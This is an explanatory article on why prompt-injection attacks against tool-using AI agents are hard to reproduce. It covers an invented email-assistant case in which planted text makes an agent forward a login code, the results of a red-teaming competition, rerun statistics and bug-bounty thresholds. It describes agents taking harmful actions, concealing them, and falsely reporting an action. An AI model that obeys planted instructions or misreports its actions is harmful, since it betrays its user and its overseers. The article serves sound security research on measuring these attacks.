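# Reproducing red-team findings against nondeterministic tool-using AI agents

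## How an attack on an AI agent can work once and then fail

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, and adds that AI red teams often look for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. Some of these teams attack AI agents, which are systems that read email, files or web pages and then act through other software. The teams report findings, which are claims that an agent did something harmful or unauthorised under stated conditions. Software engineers generally expect a well-described fault to come back when they repeat the steps that produced it, but with AI agents it may not. One team can record an attack that clearly worked, and a second team following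 the description can find that it fails most of the time.

### Agents, tools and planted text

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given text, called the prompt. It produces its output in small pieces, and for each piece it computes the probability of each possible continuation. The software running the model then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so two outputs from the same prompt can diverge at any piece.

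A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that names a function, such as one that lists the messages in an inbox, and supplies the function's inputs. An agent is a language model that chooses tool calls, receives their results and continues until a task is done. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the same loop, in which software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function) and puts the result into the next prompt.

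The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools and any memory, handles retries, and limits how long the agent can run. Two products built on the same model can behave differently because their harnesses differ, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task from a fresh start, and its trajectory is the record of messages and tool calls. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, since the agent's last message may look ordinary. The final state of the environment is separate from both. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

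Agents read data from strangers, so an attacker can plant instructions in it, hoping to make an agent act against its user. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data through a single channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the result of such an attack agent hijacking. Each CAISI test uses what the field often calls a scenario, which consists of a legitimate user task, an environment, an attacker's goal and a place where the attacker can act.

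Testers choose how much the attacker may do and record it in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, controls and may try, including how often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. Under its threat model, attackers controlled a fixed portion of one data source, such as an email. They could see the whole preceding conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Few real attackers know that much, and the organisers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

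Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of runs, or of attacker goals, that they count as successful attacks. Readers need to know which share is being reported to interpret the rate. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, about 3.2%. Participants formally submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and dividing by that number instead gives 12.8%.

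### Two teams and one inbox

In an invented but ordinary case, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. One message contains a login code. Another, from a stranger, contains planted text asking the assistant to forward that code to an outside address. Attacks of this kind are well known. NIST lists forwarding mail to an attacker's inbox among the risks of putting a model into an email client, and one task in CAISI's tests was to send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient.

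Team A runs the scenario 20 times, and the agent forwards the code in 6 runs, an attack success rate of 30%. Team B follows Team A's write-up and also runs the scenario 20 times, but the agent forwards the code only once, a rate of 5%.

A single successful run goes through the following steps, and the two teams' runs could differ at every one of them.

1. The harness assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. Team B may have worded the request differently, or its copy of the assistant may come with newer instructions.
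2. The model produces its first output, a call to the tool that fetches mail. The teams may have reached different versions of the model. Even with the same version, the random draws differ, and one run may open every message while another fetches only the subject lines.
3. The harness executes the call and the mail tool returns the messages, with the planted one among them. The two inboxes may hold different mail in a different order. If team B's tool cuts long messages short, the planted text may never reach the model at all.
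4. The harness adds this result to the prompt, and the model produces its next output. In most runs that is a summary. In a successful attack it is a call to the tool that sends mail, with the outside address as recipient and the login code in the body. Every earlier difference bears on this output, and new random draws come on top.
5. The harness executes the second call and the tool returns a confirmation. A live mail service might block the message, and some harnesses would stop to ask the user for permission. A stand-in for the mail service might simply confirm whatever it receives.
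6. The model writes the summary for the user and the run ends. In the final state, the sent folder holds a message to a stranger with the code in it. The summary may mention this or leave it out.
7. A person or a program scores the run. Team A may have counted every call that tried to send the code, and team B only those runs in which the message went out and the user got no hint of it.

The email task takes two tool calls. Agents that resolve issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues, and one flawed early step can affect all the later ones. Longer runs give two teams' attempts more chances to diverge.

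### What could account for six and one

An attack may work once and then fail only because the model samples its output at random. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows this in the simpler case of chat prompts without tools. The researchers drew 49 outputs for each prompt under each configuration of a model. In one setting, some prompts produced a successful attack on some of the 49 draws and failed on the rest. The classifiers that scored the outputs always gave the same verdict on the same text, so the variation came from the model's output. Telling how far apart two success counts out of 20 can be by chance alone requires a statistical calculation.

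The competition provides evidence closer to the two teams' situation. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed on those models the second time. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns succeeded, about the same rate as on several weaker models. Some of these failures should be expected because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, so the collection included attacks that had succeeded by luck as well as dependable ones. The same selection occurs whenever a red team writes up the attempt that worked. The reruns do not isolate the model's randomness, though, because in some scenarios another language model simulated the tools' responses, which could also have changed.

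An attack can also fail because the model or its settings have changed. Team B may have tested a week later, after the provider had replaced the version behind the same product name, or it may have used a different setting. In the competition's reruns, the collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap is due to how the attacks were selected, since some were included because they had beaten the older model and none because they had beaten the newer one. Settings had a smaller effect in the one case the organisers tried, where 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 when it reasoned in writing before answering and 35% when it did not.

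Team A's write-up may also have included the planted message but left out the rest of the inbox, because the team assumed it was only background. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. It reports attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, that varied only how far into the sequence of tool calls the planted text appeared. Each position had 20 trials at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice from the output. The attack succeeded in 12 trials with the text in the first tool result, 4 in the second, 2 in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. Without planted text, the agent never took the harmful action. Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty (the paper puts the true rate for the first position between 39% and 78%), but a fall from 12 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance.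 An assistant that opens messages one at a time could show the same pattern if team B's planted message sat further down the inbox.

The planted text itself matters at least as much. If team A described its attack only in general terms, perhaps to avoid publishing a working one, team B had to write its own, which may succeed at a very different rate. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, the strongest attack it already had worked 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which red teamers had developed for that model, worked 81% of the time.

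Differences in the mail tool are easier to overlook, because both teams would describe it as a tool that reads and sends mail. In the competition, some tools returned responses prepared in advance, and others returned responses that a language model generated during the run. Either kind can simulate a mail service, but the two may give the agent different inboxes and different responses when it tries to send a message.

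The two teams may also have seen much the same behaviour and counted it differently. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, most scenarios required the agent both to take the harmful action and to conceal it in its final answer. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the final answer, so the published rate for the model is 8.5%. In the experiment on the position of planted text, by contrast, an attack succeeded as soon as the attacker's target appeared in the details of an action call, whatever the agent told the user afterwards. A team that moved from the looser criterion to the stricter one could see its success rate halve even if the agent had not changed.

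These explanations can all be true at once, and 6 and 1 are compatible with all of them. Huo and colleagues describe the same problem for agent failures in general, where a developer may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a genuine defect, chance in sampling, a condition in the environment or some interaction among them. They compare it to flaky tests, which are software tests that both pass and fail on unchanged code.

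### Who needs the answer

What the developer of the email assistant should fix, if anything, depends on why the two teams' results differ. If chance explains the gap, both teams' set-ups have the weakness, and a few failed attempts in a retest would not be evidence that a fix had worked. If a model update explains it, the problem may already be smaller than team A's report suggests. If team B's mail tool cut off the planted text, team B hardly tested the attack, so its result is not evidence that the assistant resists it.

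The rate can also determine whether a report gets attention. Under the safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, which rewards outsiders for reporting problems, a prompt injection must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Neither 6 in 20 nor 1 in 20 would qualify. This threshold keeps the company from investigating one-off flukes, but it is a poor guide to the danger when an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attacker who sends the same message to 200 people with such an assistant would collect about ten codes at team B's rate, if the rate held. In CAISI's own tests, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when each task was attempted 25 times.

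A buyer choosing between models could take 30% and 5% for the scores of two different products, when here they may well come from one. The vendor could truthfully quote the lower figure and a competitor the higher one. In its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI expects evaluation reports to inform procurement but acknowledges that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge".

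The mistake is most tempting when a researcher is testing a defence. If team B had installed a filter against planted instructions before its 20 runs, the filter would seem to have caused the drop from 6 successes to 1, even though the same drop occurred in the example without a filter. NIST observes that results from papers on attacks and defences routinely can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions and methods. It adds that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers did not foresee.

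## What it means to reproduce a finding

Team A saw six successes in 20 runs, and team B later saw one in 20. Whether team B reproduced team A's finding depends on how much of team A's set-up it used and on exactly what team A claimed.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) puts badges on papers whose results another team has confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the other team reproduces a result if it obtains the measurement using the original authors' artifacts, such as their code and data, and replicates it if it uses artifacts it developed completely independently. Repeatability means that a team can obtain its own result again with its own set-up. ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match other sciences, so older computing papers may use the two words the other way round.

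In the email example, team A would show repeatability by running its scenario another 20 times with the same harness, inbox and model version and getting a similar count. Team B would reproduce the result by getting a similar count with team A's setup, planted message and scoring code. To replicate it, team B would build its own mail tool and inbox, write its own planted message, and again find that the assistant forwards login codes. Team B actually followed a write-up and filled the gaps itself, which is closer to replication, so its low count doesn't show that team A measured anything wrongly.

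Both of ACM's definitions require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision" and on multiple trials. This suits agents well because it requires agreement within a margin, not identical runs. But Team A stated no margin for its 30%, so a reader can't tell from the definitions whether 5% agrees with it. Reproduction also requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions. A commercial model runs on its provider's computers, and if the provider changes the model, neither team can restore the old conditions.

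### Four claims that one finding can contain

"The assistant leaks login codes" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | In the email example | What would reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The assistant can send a login code to a stranger | One more correctly scored success under the stated conditions |
| Rate | It does so in about 30% of runs | A new batch of runs under the same conditions, with a share that agrees within the stated margin |
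| Comparison | It is safer than a rival assistant | New batches on both systems under matching conditions, with the same system ahead by more than chance would explain |
| Cause | The planted message made it send the code | New runs with and without the planted message, and the same difference between them |

Team B's single success, if scored correctly, reproduces the existence claim. If all 20 runs had failed, that would have been strong evidence against team A's rate but only weak evidence against the existence claim. With a true rate of 30%, all 20 runs fail in less than one in a thousand batches, but with a true rate of 5%, they all fail about 36% of the time.

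A team can also reproduce a rate but be wrong about its cause. Suppose the team blames the planted message, but the assistant sometimes forwards codes because of an odd instruction from its developer. The number of forwarded codes will be about the same each time, whatever the planted message contains. Just repeating the attack can't reveal the mistake, so causal claims need a matched control, a copy of the scenario that lacks only the suspected cause.

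### Is one recorded success enough?

Many people in security would say that team B's runs hardly matter, since an attacker needs only one success. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. In the recorded run, the agent really did take the harmful action.
2. A real attacker could bring about the conditions of that run.
3. The agent now in use is similar enough to the tested one that the attack still has some chance of working.
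4. The attacker can make many attempts cheaply, and failed attempts don't prevent later ones.
5. A single success does enough harm to matter.

The conclusion is that the system has a weakness worth fixing, whether or not anyone sees the attack work again.

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, however small, enough attempts will almost certainly show that an attack can succeed. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at a constant 4.7% would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The shortfall suggests that some targets resist nearly every attempt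 while others fail after only a few. Repeated attempts still help the attacker a great deal, but they don't guarantee success against any particular target.

The argument doesn't establish how often an attack works. A recorded success could come from an attack that works every other time or from one that works once in 100,000 attempts, and a developer deciding what to fix this week has reason to care which. Three harder cases raise doubts about particular premises.

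If a team sees one success in 5,000 runs, the seriousness of the finding depends almost entirely on how many attempts an attacker can make. At that rate, a message sent to 10,000 inboxes would succeed about twice. But a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a standard 95% interval from roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. If the team varied the planted text from run to run, the text that worked may also be far more effective than average, so the easiest next step is to run that exact text again.

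If the provider has withdrawn the model version on which an attack succeeded, nobody can run the same test again. The claim that the attack worked may still be true, and a complete trajectory can support it, but we can no longer assume that today's agent resembles the tested one. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reports about the company's AI assistant, requires a vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. That is reasonable for a programme that pays for problems the company can still fix. The old attack is still worth trying on the successor, because a new version may be more resistant without being immune.

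The argument fails outright when the judge recorded a success by mistake. Suppose the judge is a language model that reads only the agent's last message. The agent writes that it has forwarded the code, although it never called the tool that sends mail, and the judge counts a success. More runs won't expose the mistake if the same judge scores them, so someone has to check the sent folder. Otherwise, team B could borrow all of team A's artifacts, including the judge, and reproduce the result in ACM's sense even though the agent never sent the code. Judge errors matter most when successes are rare, since a judge that wrongly counts one harmless run in a thousand as a success will report about five successes in 5,000 harmless runs.

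### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, provides a large set of recorded successful attacks and an attempt to repeat them. Gray Swan hosted it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and designed it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attack attempts were spread over 41 scenarios (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Some used agents that call tools, such as email assistants, shopping bots and smart home controllers. Others used coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen.

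A program checked each submission for the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's visible response, including whether it concealed the action when the scenario required that. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The organisers had used the other four scenarios in a pilot. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that they were running out.

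The existence claim is therefore secure for all 13 models. The rates are harder to interpret, because participants chose what to attack and how hard to try, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* instead emphasises that the models differed sharply and that capability did not consistently predict resistance.

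To measure how well the attacks transferred between models, the organisers removed duplicates from the successful attacks and took up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They reran the resulting 2,679 attacks on all 13 models, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images. In the matrix of results, each row holds the attacks that originally succeeded against one model, and each column shows how they performed against one target model. Dziemian describes the diagonal cells, where the two models are the same, as re-test rates on the original model.

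Only 44 attacks in the collection had first broken Opus 4.5. For each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the reruns on the model an attack had first broken succeeded, so at least 22 of the 44 broke Opus 4.5 a second time. The 44 attacks also worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%. But practically none of the 276 attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

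The reruns reproduced the broad ranking of the models much better than the attack success rates. Across the whole collection, attacks succeeded between 2.5% and 53% of the time depending on the target, far above the competition's 0.5% to 8.5%. Higher rates were expected because the collection contained only attacks that had succeeded before. The Claude models remained the most resistant, and the weaker models stayed weak. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had clearly been the easiest model to break in the competition, was no longer last. Attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time in the reruns, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

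### Why a successful attack often fails the second time

Some attacks recorded as successful fail on a rerun because they succeeded by chance the first time.

Suppose each attack string, meaning the exact text that the attacker plants, has its own probability *p* of working on a given run, and that some strings are better than others. A tester picks a string at random and runs it once. The chance that it works is the average of *p* over all strings, written E[*p*]. For a particular string, the chance of working on two independent runs is *p*², so for a string picked at random it is E[*p*²]. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the chance that a string which worked once works again:

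P(works again, given that it worked once) = E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attack strings once each, and *p* is a string's probability of success on any run. If 900 strings have *p* = 0.02 and 100 have *p* = 0.5, about 18 of the weak strings and 50 of the strong ones succeed, or 6.8% of the total. When the tester reruns those 68, about 25 of the strong strings work again and almost none of the weak ones do. The expected success rate on the rerun is therefore about 37%, which is the average of *p*² (0.02536) divided by the average of *p* (0.068).

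So 63% of the recorded successes fail on the rerun, though the agent has not changed. A reader who expected them all to work would suspect that the provider had patched the model. The 37% that succeed again is still more than five times the pool's average, because strings that succeed on the first run tend to be the strong ones. A red team that reports only the rerun rate of its best attacks will make the agent look much weaker against ordinary attempts than it is.

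One failed rerun is poor evidence that the original success was a fluke. Of the 43 or so strings that work once and then fail, 25 are strong, so such a string is still more likely to be strong than weak. A second success is far more informative, because nearly 99% of the strings that work twice are strong. About 49% of the strings that work twice also work a third time.

The formula assumes that the tester tried each string once before collecting the successes. If the tester had tried every string up to ten times and kept those that worked at least once, the collection would have included many more weak strings, and the rerun rate would fall from 37% to about 20%. With unlimited tries, every string would eventually qualify, and the rerun rate would fall to the pool's average of 6.8%. A recorded success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many times the string was tried.

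The competition's results fit this picture, although its participants were refining their attacks rather than drawing them at random. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had had the same 0.5% chance, rerunning the 44 successes would most likely have produced no successes, and certainly not 22. Most attempts must have had almost no chance, while a small number were quite dependable. The diagonal can't show how dependable each attack was, because it averages over many attacks and each was rerun only once. A rerun rate of 50% could come from attacks that all work half the time, or from a mixture of attacks that always work and lucky ones that almost never do. Rerunning the attacks that worked the second time would distinguish these cases, because nearly all of them would work again if the attacks were a mixture, but only about half would if every attack worked half the time. The organisers acknowledge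 that testing each attack once can give unreliable results, and they would prefer repeated tests.

### Minimum reproduction rates in bug bounties

Companies that pay outsiders for security reports have to decide how often an attack must work before they accept it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often occur in probabilistic systems, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Companies have responded in different ways.

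OpenAI's 50% minimum, mentioned earlier, applies to third-party prompt injection and data theft. For other harmful actions by its agents, its announcement gives no such figure but requires a report to show plausible and material harm. The policy Anthropic published in May 2026 for its public bounty requires reproducible steps and a working proof of concept but sets no minimum rate. That bounty covers infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block) and other problems with what the model writes. Anthropic has run a separate programme for some of these, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks. "Universal" refers to how widely a jailbreak works, not how often it works when repeated.

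Microsoft's Copilot rules set no minimum rate either. Microsoft grades prompt injection mainly by its consequences and partly by how easy it is to exploit. An attack that takes another user's data without that user clicking on anything ranks as critical. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rejects reports showing only that planted text can influence its coding assistant, and asks for a concrete security impact, such as an action that bypasses a required confirmation. When Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but still encouraged researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

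A 50% minimum conflicts with the one-success argument, which does not require an attack to work half the time. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, argues that such a rule would exclude most real findings. It calculates that if an agent makes a million tool calls a day, an attack that works 8% of the time would cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers daily. That figure is right only if every call encounters the attack. If one call in 10,000 did, there would be eight unauthorised transfers a day, which any bank would still want to know about.

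The argument overlooks a practical reason for the minimum, which is that developers need to check whether a fix has worked. If an attack used to succeed half the time and the fix did nothing, five attempts in a row would still fail about 3% of the time. For an attack that succeeded 5% of the time, the same assurance takes 68 failures in a row. A company with many reports and few people to read them may reasonably start with attacks it can check in an afternoon. But it can do that by putting the rarer attacks later in the queue or paying less for them. If it rejects them altogether, it may never learn about some that are easy to repeat and do serious harm.

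A minimum rate is also hard to apply without a stated number of runs, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. Suppose a reviewer tries each attack four times and accepts it if at least two attempts work. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail this check 31% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass 35% of the time. So two researchers who submitted the same attack could get different decisions.

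Microsoft's older standard for high-quality reports leaves more room for attacks that work only occasionally. For reports received before 20 October 2026, *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* defines a reliable proof of concept as one that runs automatically where possible and will "reproduce reliably within a reasonable period of time". If an attack works 5% of the time, a script that makes 60 independent attempts will succeed at least once in about 95% of runs. On a natural reading, that script could count as reliable even though most attempts fail.

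## What research on flaky software tests offers

Research on flaky software tests has measured how often intermittent failures recur and how they depend on whatever else is running. Red teams can use much of this work, but they can't adopt its most common remedy unchanged, which is to rerun a failed test and dismiss the failure if the test then passes.

### Why a test should give the same result every time

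Regression testing means running a collection of tests, called a test suite, after each change to a program to check that everything that used to work still does. If a test passed before the change and fails after it, developers look for the fault in what they changed. Luo, Hariri and colleagues pointed out in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014) that this reasoning assumes a test always gives the same result on the same code. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Developers may spend hours looking for a fault that their change didn't cause, or they may get so used to the test failing that they ignore a failure caused by a real fault.

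Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree, although only about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Google had earlier told Luo and colleagues that flaky tests caused only 4.6% of its test failures. The 84% and 4.6% figures can both be right because a broken test keeps failing until someone repairs it, which adds many failures but only one change from pass to fail, while a flaky test can switch back and forth repeatedly.

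*Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews 651 articles on flaky tests. It cites a report from GitHub that in 2020, one commit in eleven (a commit is a saved set of code changes) had at least one failed build because of a flaky test.

### What makes software tests flaky

Luo and colleagues searched the commit messages of Apache Software Foundation projects for "intermit" or "flak". They found flaky tests in 51 projects, inspected 201 commits that appeared to fix one, and could classify the cause in 161 of them.

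In 74 of the 161 cases (46%), the test didn't wait properly for something to finish. One test started a server, paused for two seconds and assumed the server was ready, so it failed whenever the server took longer. The developers fixed it by making the test wait for the server's response. Another 32 cases (20%) involved threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, interfering with one another. In 19 cases (12%), the result depended on the order in which the tests ran. For example, several tests in one project read a file that another test had to write first.

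Random numbers caused only four of the 161, but randomness is a much more common cause in software that uses it on purpose. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, examined 75 bug reports and fixes from 20 such projects and traced 45 to algorithms that are random by design. AI agents resemble these projects more than they resemble ordinary software, but they also use servers, files and other programs, so the ordinary causes of flakiness can affect them too.

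Some flaky tests are caused by bugs in the program under test. About 24% of the fixes that Luo and colleagues studied changed that program, and 94% of those repaired a real bug. A team at Google looked at reliable tests that had become flaky after a code change the team could identify, and found that the cause was a bug in the product one time in six. Both figures come from cases that someone had managed to trace, so they don't give the share of all flaky tests that point to real bugs. In 2016, Google kept no accurate count of how often flaky tests were masking bugs.

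Google's analysis, published in 2017, also found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky, with a roughly linear trend. It measured a test's size as the size of the compiled program containing the test and everything needed to run it. Larger tests tend to involve more code and more components, as do longer agent tasks, but the slope of Google's trend can't be used to forecast flakiness in agents.

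### Four thousand runs of every test suite

Most developers see a flaky test fail a few times and never learn its failure rate. To measure this rate, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns in Java*, studied 44 modules from open-source Java projects. They ran each module's test suite 4,000 times, in 40 batches of 100, and started each batch on a fresh virtual machine. They ran the groups of tests in up to 21 different orders, depending on the module. They found 107 flaky tests in 26 of the modules, then ran each of those tests another 4,000 times on its own.

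The median failure rate among the tests was below 0.5%, and the rarest failure occurred once in 4,000 runs. A test that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of passing 100 runs in a row.

Failure rates also depended heavily on test order. Of the 98 tests run in more than two orders, 70 had failure rates that differed between orders by more than chance would readily explain. For three quarters of the 98, more than half of the orders produced no failures. Lam and colleagues showed that order changed how often tests failed, even for most of the many such tests that earlier studies had called "non-order-dependent". Those studies had used the label because no order made the tests fail every time.

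After a test fails, developers often run it alone, which is faster and looks cleaner. When the researchers ran each of the 107 tests alone repeatedly, only 50 both passed and failed. Of those 50, 28 failed more often alone than in the suite and 19 failed less often.

One test, which had to start a server and finish within 1.5 seconds, failed in 39.1% of its isolated runs but in only 10.9% of its runs within the suite. When other tests ran first, Java's just-in-time compiler had often already translated the shared code into a faster form, so the server started quickly enough. Within the suite, the test's failure rate ranged from 0% to 20.1% depending on the order of the tests, so developers could correctly report very different failure rates for the same test.

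Running tests in isolation can also hide a failure. Three tests of network operations created a file to mark each port they used and never deleted the files. The tests shared 152 ports, so when they ran together they ran out after about 50 rounds and then failed every time. When they ran separately, each test used only 100 ports before the researchers moved to a fresh machine, so none ever failed.

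A red team faces the same choice when it writes up an attack. Reducing the scenario to one planted message in an otherwise empty inbox makes it easier to share, but may also change the success rate, as the earlier experiment on the position of planted text suggests.

Lam and colleagues therefore advise developers looking for flaky tests to try many orders a few times each, instead of a few orders many times. Suppose a test can fail in only one out of five orders, and fails in 20% of runs in those orders. Running a single random order 100 times gives about a 20% chance of seeing a failure, because most orders never produce one. Running 20 random orders five times each raises that chance to about 94%. The advice suits a red team that wants to know whether an attack can work at all, but measuring the success rate under one exact set of conditions still requires repeating those conditions.

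### How the remedies work

**Reruns.** The simplest remedy is to run a failed test again on the same code. Luo and colleagues reported in 2014 that Google reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. Developers could also mark a test as flaky in advance, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco acknowledged that under this rule a broken 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report the fault, and that developers have less reason to repair a test that rarely bothers them. Lam and colleagues found ten reruns hard to justify, since about 88% of their flaky tests never failed more than five times in a row.

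Google also had a tool that monitored each test's flakiness and quarantined any test that became too flaky. The tool removed the test from the set that could block a release and filed a bug report. This let developers go on working, but Micco warned that it "could easily mask a real race condition", a fault that depends on which of two operations happens first.

**Isolation.** To stop tests from affecting one another, developers restore shared files and variables between tests or give each run a new machine. Luo and colleagues studied 19 cases related to test order, and developers fixed 14 of them by setting up or cleaning the shared state. Developers can also replace outside services with mocks, stand-ins that return prepared or generated responses.

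Running tests in random order makes hidden dependencies between them show up as failures. An earlier tool that could shuffle both individual tests and the groups containing them reported 60 flaky tests that Lam and colleagues' 4,000 runs missed in the same modules. Some of the tool's reports were false alarms.

**A flakiness score.** Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* starts from the view that every real-world test is flaky to some extent, so the useful question is how flaky. Its model gives each test two unknown numbers. The first, *p*_b, is the probability of a "bad state", in which the code or the outside world makes the test fail every time. The second, *p*_f, is the probability that the test fails even though the state is good, and this is the flakiness score. If the system retries each failure once under the same conditions, there are three possible results:

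- pass at once: (1 − *p*_b)(1 − *p*_f)
- fail, then pass: (1 − *p*_b) *p*_f (1 − *p*_f)
- fail twice: *p*_b + (1 − *p*_b) *p*_f²

With *p*_b at 1% and *p*_f at 5%, about 60 of every 1,000 tests fail at first. About 47 of those pass on the retry and 12 or 13 fail again, including the ten in a bad state. Facebook estimates these two probabilities, and how uncertain they are, from the record of passes and failures. Developers' ordinary work already produces this record, so Facebook needs no extra runs. When a test's score rises, the system opens a ticket for the test's owner.

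**Many random seeds.** A seed is the starting value that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. Developers often fix the seed so that a test always gives the same result, but Dutta and colleagues argue that this can hide bugs. Their tool, FLASH, varies the seed instead. It looks for tests that compare a computed value with a limit, such as one that requires a game-playing program to score more than 20 points. It runs each of these tests 30 times with different seeds and records the value each time. It then compares the average of the first 10% of the values with the average of the last 50%. If the two are too far apart, it adds ten runs and checks again, up to 500 runs. Finally, it uses the collected values to estimate how often the test will fail.

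FLASH found 11 previously unreported flaky tests across 17 projects, and developers confirmed ten of them. In a separate trial, the researchers removed the fixed seeds from one project's tests and found a limit that was too strict for the less precise arithmetic in one of its configurations. However, the developers of another project rejected a looser limit because they preferred to examine every failure, even one caused only by a changed sequence of random numbers.

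### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Research on flaky tests mostly deals with nondeterminism that developers can remove without changing the product, such as a timing error in a test. Rasheed and colleagues excluded studies of intentionally randomized algorithms. An agent's randomness is part of the product, because each user gets a new sample of the model's output. If a red team suppresses that randomness to make an attack repeatable, it learns about one path the agent can take, but not how often users will encounter it.

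Ignoring an intermittent failure is already risky in ordinary software, because race conditions reach users too, and the bugs that Luo and colleagues found behind flaky tests were real. With agents, ignoring one is a mistake in nearly every case where the harmful action really took place.

A later pass doesn't undo a successful attack. When a test fails because it waited two seconds instead of three, a pass on the next run shows that the program can do its job. But if an email assistant forwards a login code to a stranger on one run and behaves well on the next, the stranger still has the code. Facebook's engineers observed that developers trust a passing test, while "a failure is merely a hint to run the test again". For attacks, it makes more sense to reverse this. One correctly scored success shows that the agent can do harm, and a failed attempt is a reason to try again.

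The rerun rules would often miss or mislabel working attacks on agents. Team A's attack worked in 30% of runs, so a test that reports a problem only after three failures in a row would report it 2.7% of the time. At team B's rate of 5%, the test would report the attack about once in 8,000 checks. Under the rule of ten reruns, an attack that worked 90% of the time would still have a 65% chance of being labeled "flaky".

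Facebook's score has a similar problem. It counts a failure as flakiness if the test could have passed under the same conditions, which is true of any attack that works only some of the time. The model would therefore put all of team A's 30% under *p*_f and almost nothing under *p*_b. The number would be about right, but calling it flakiness would suggest a fault in the test.

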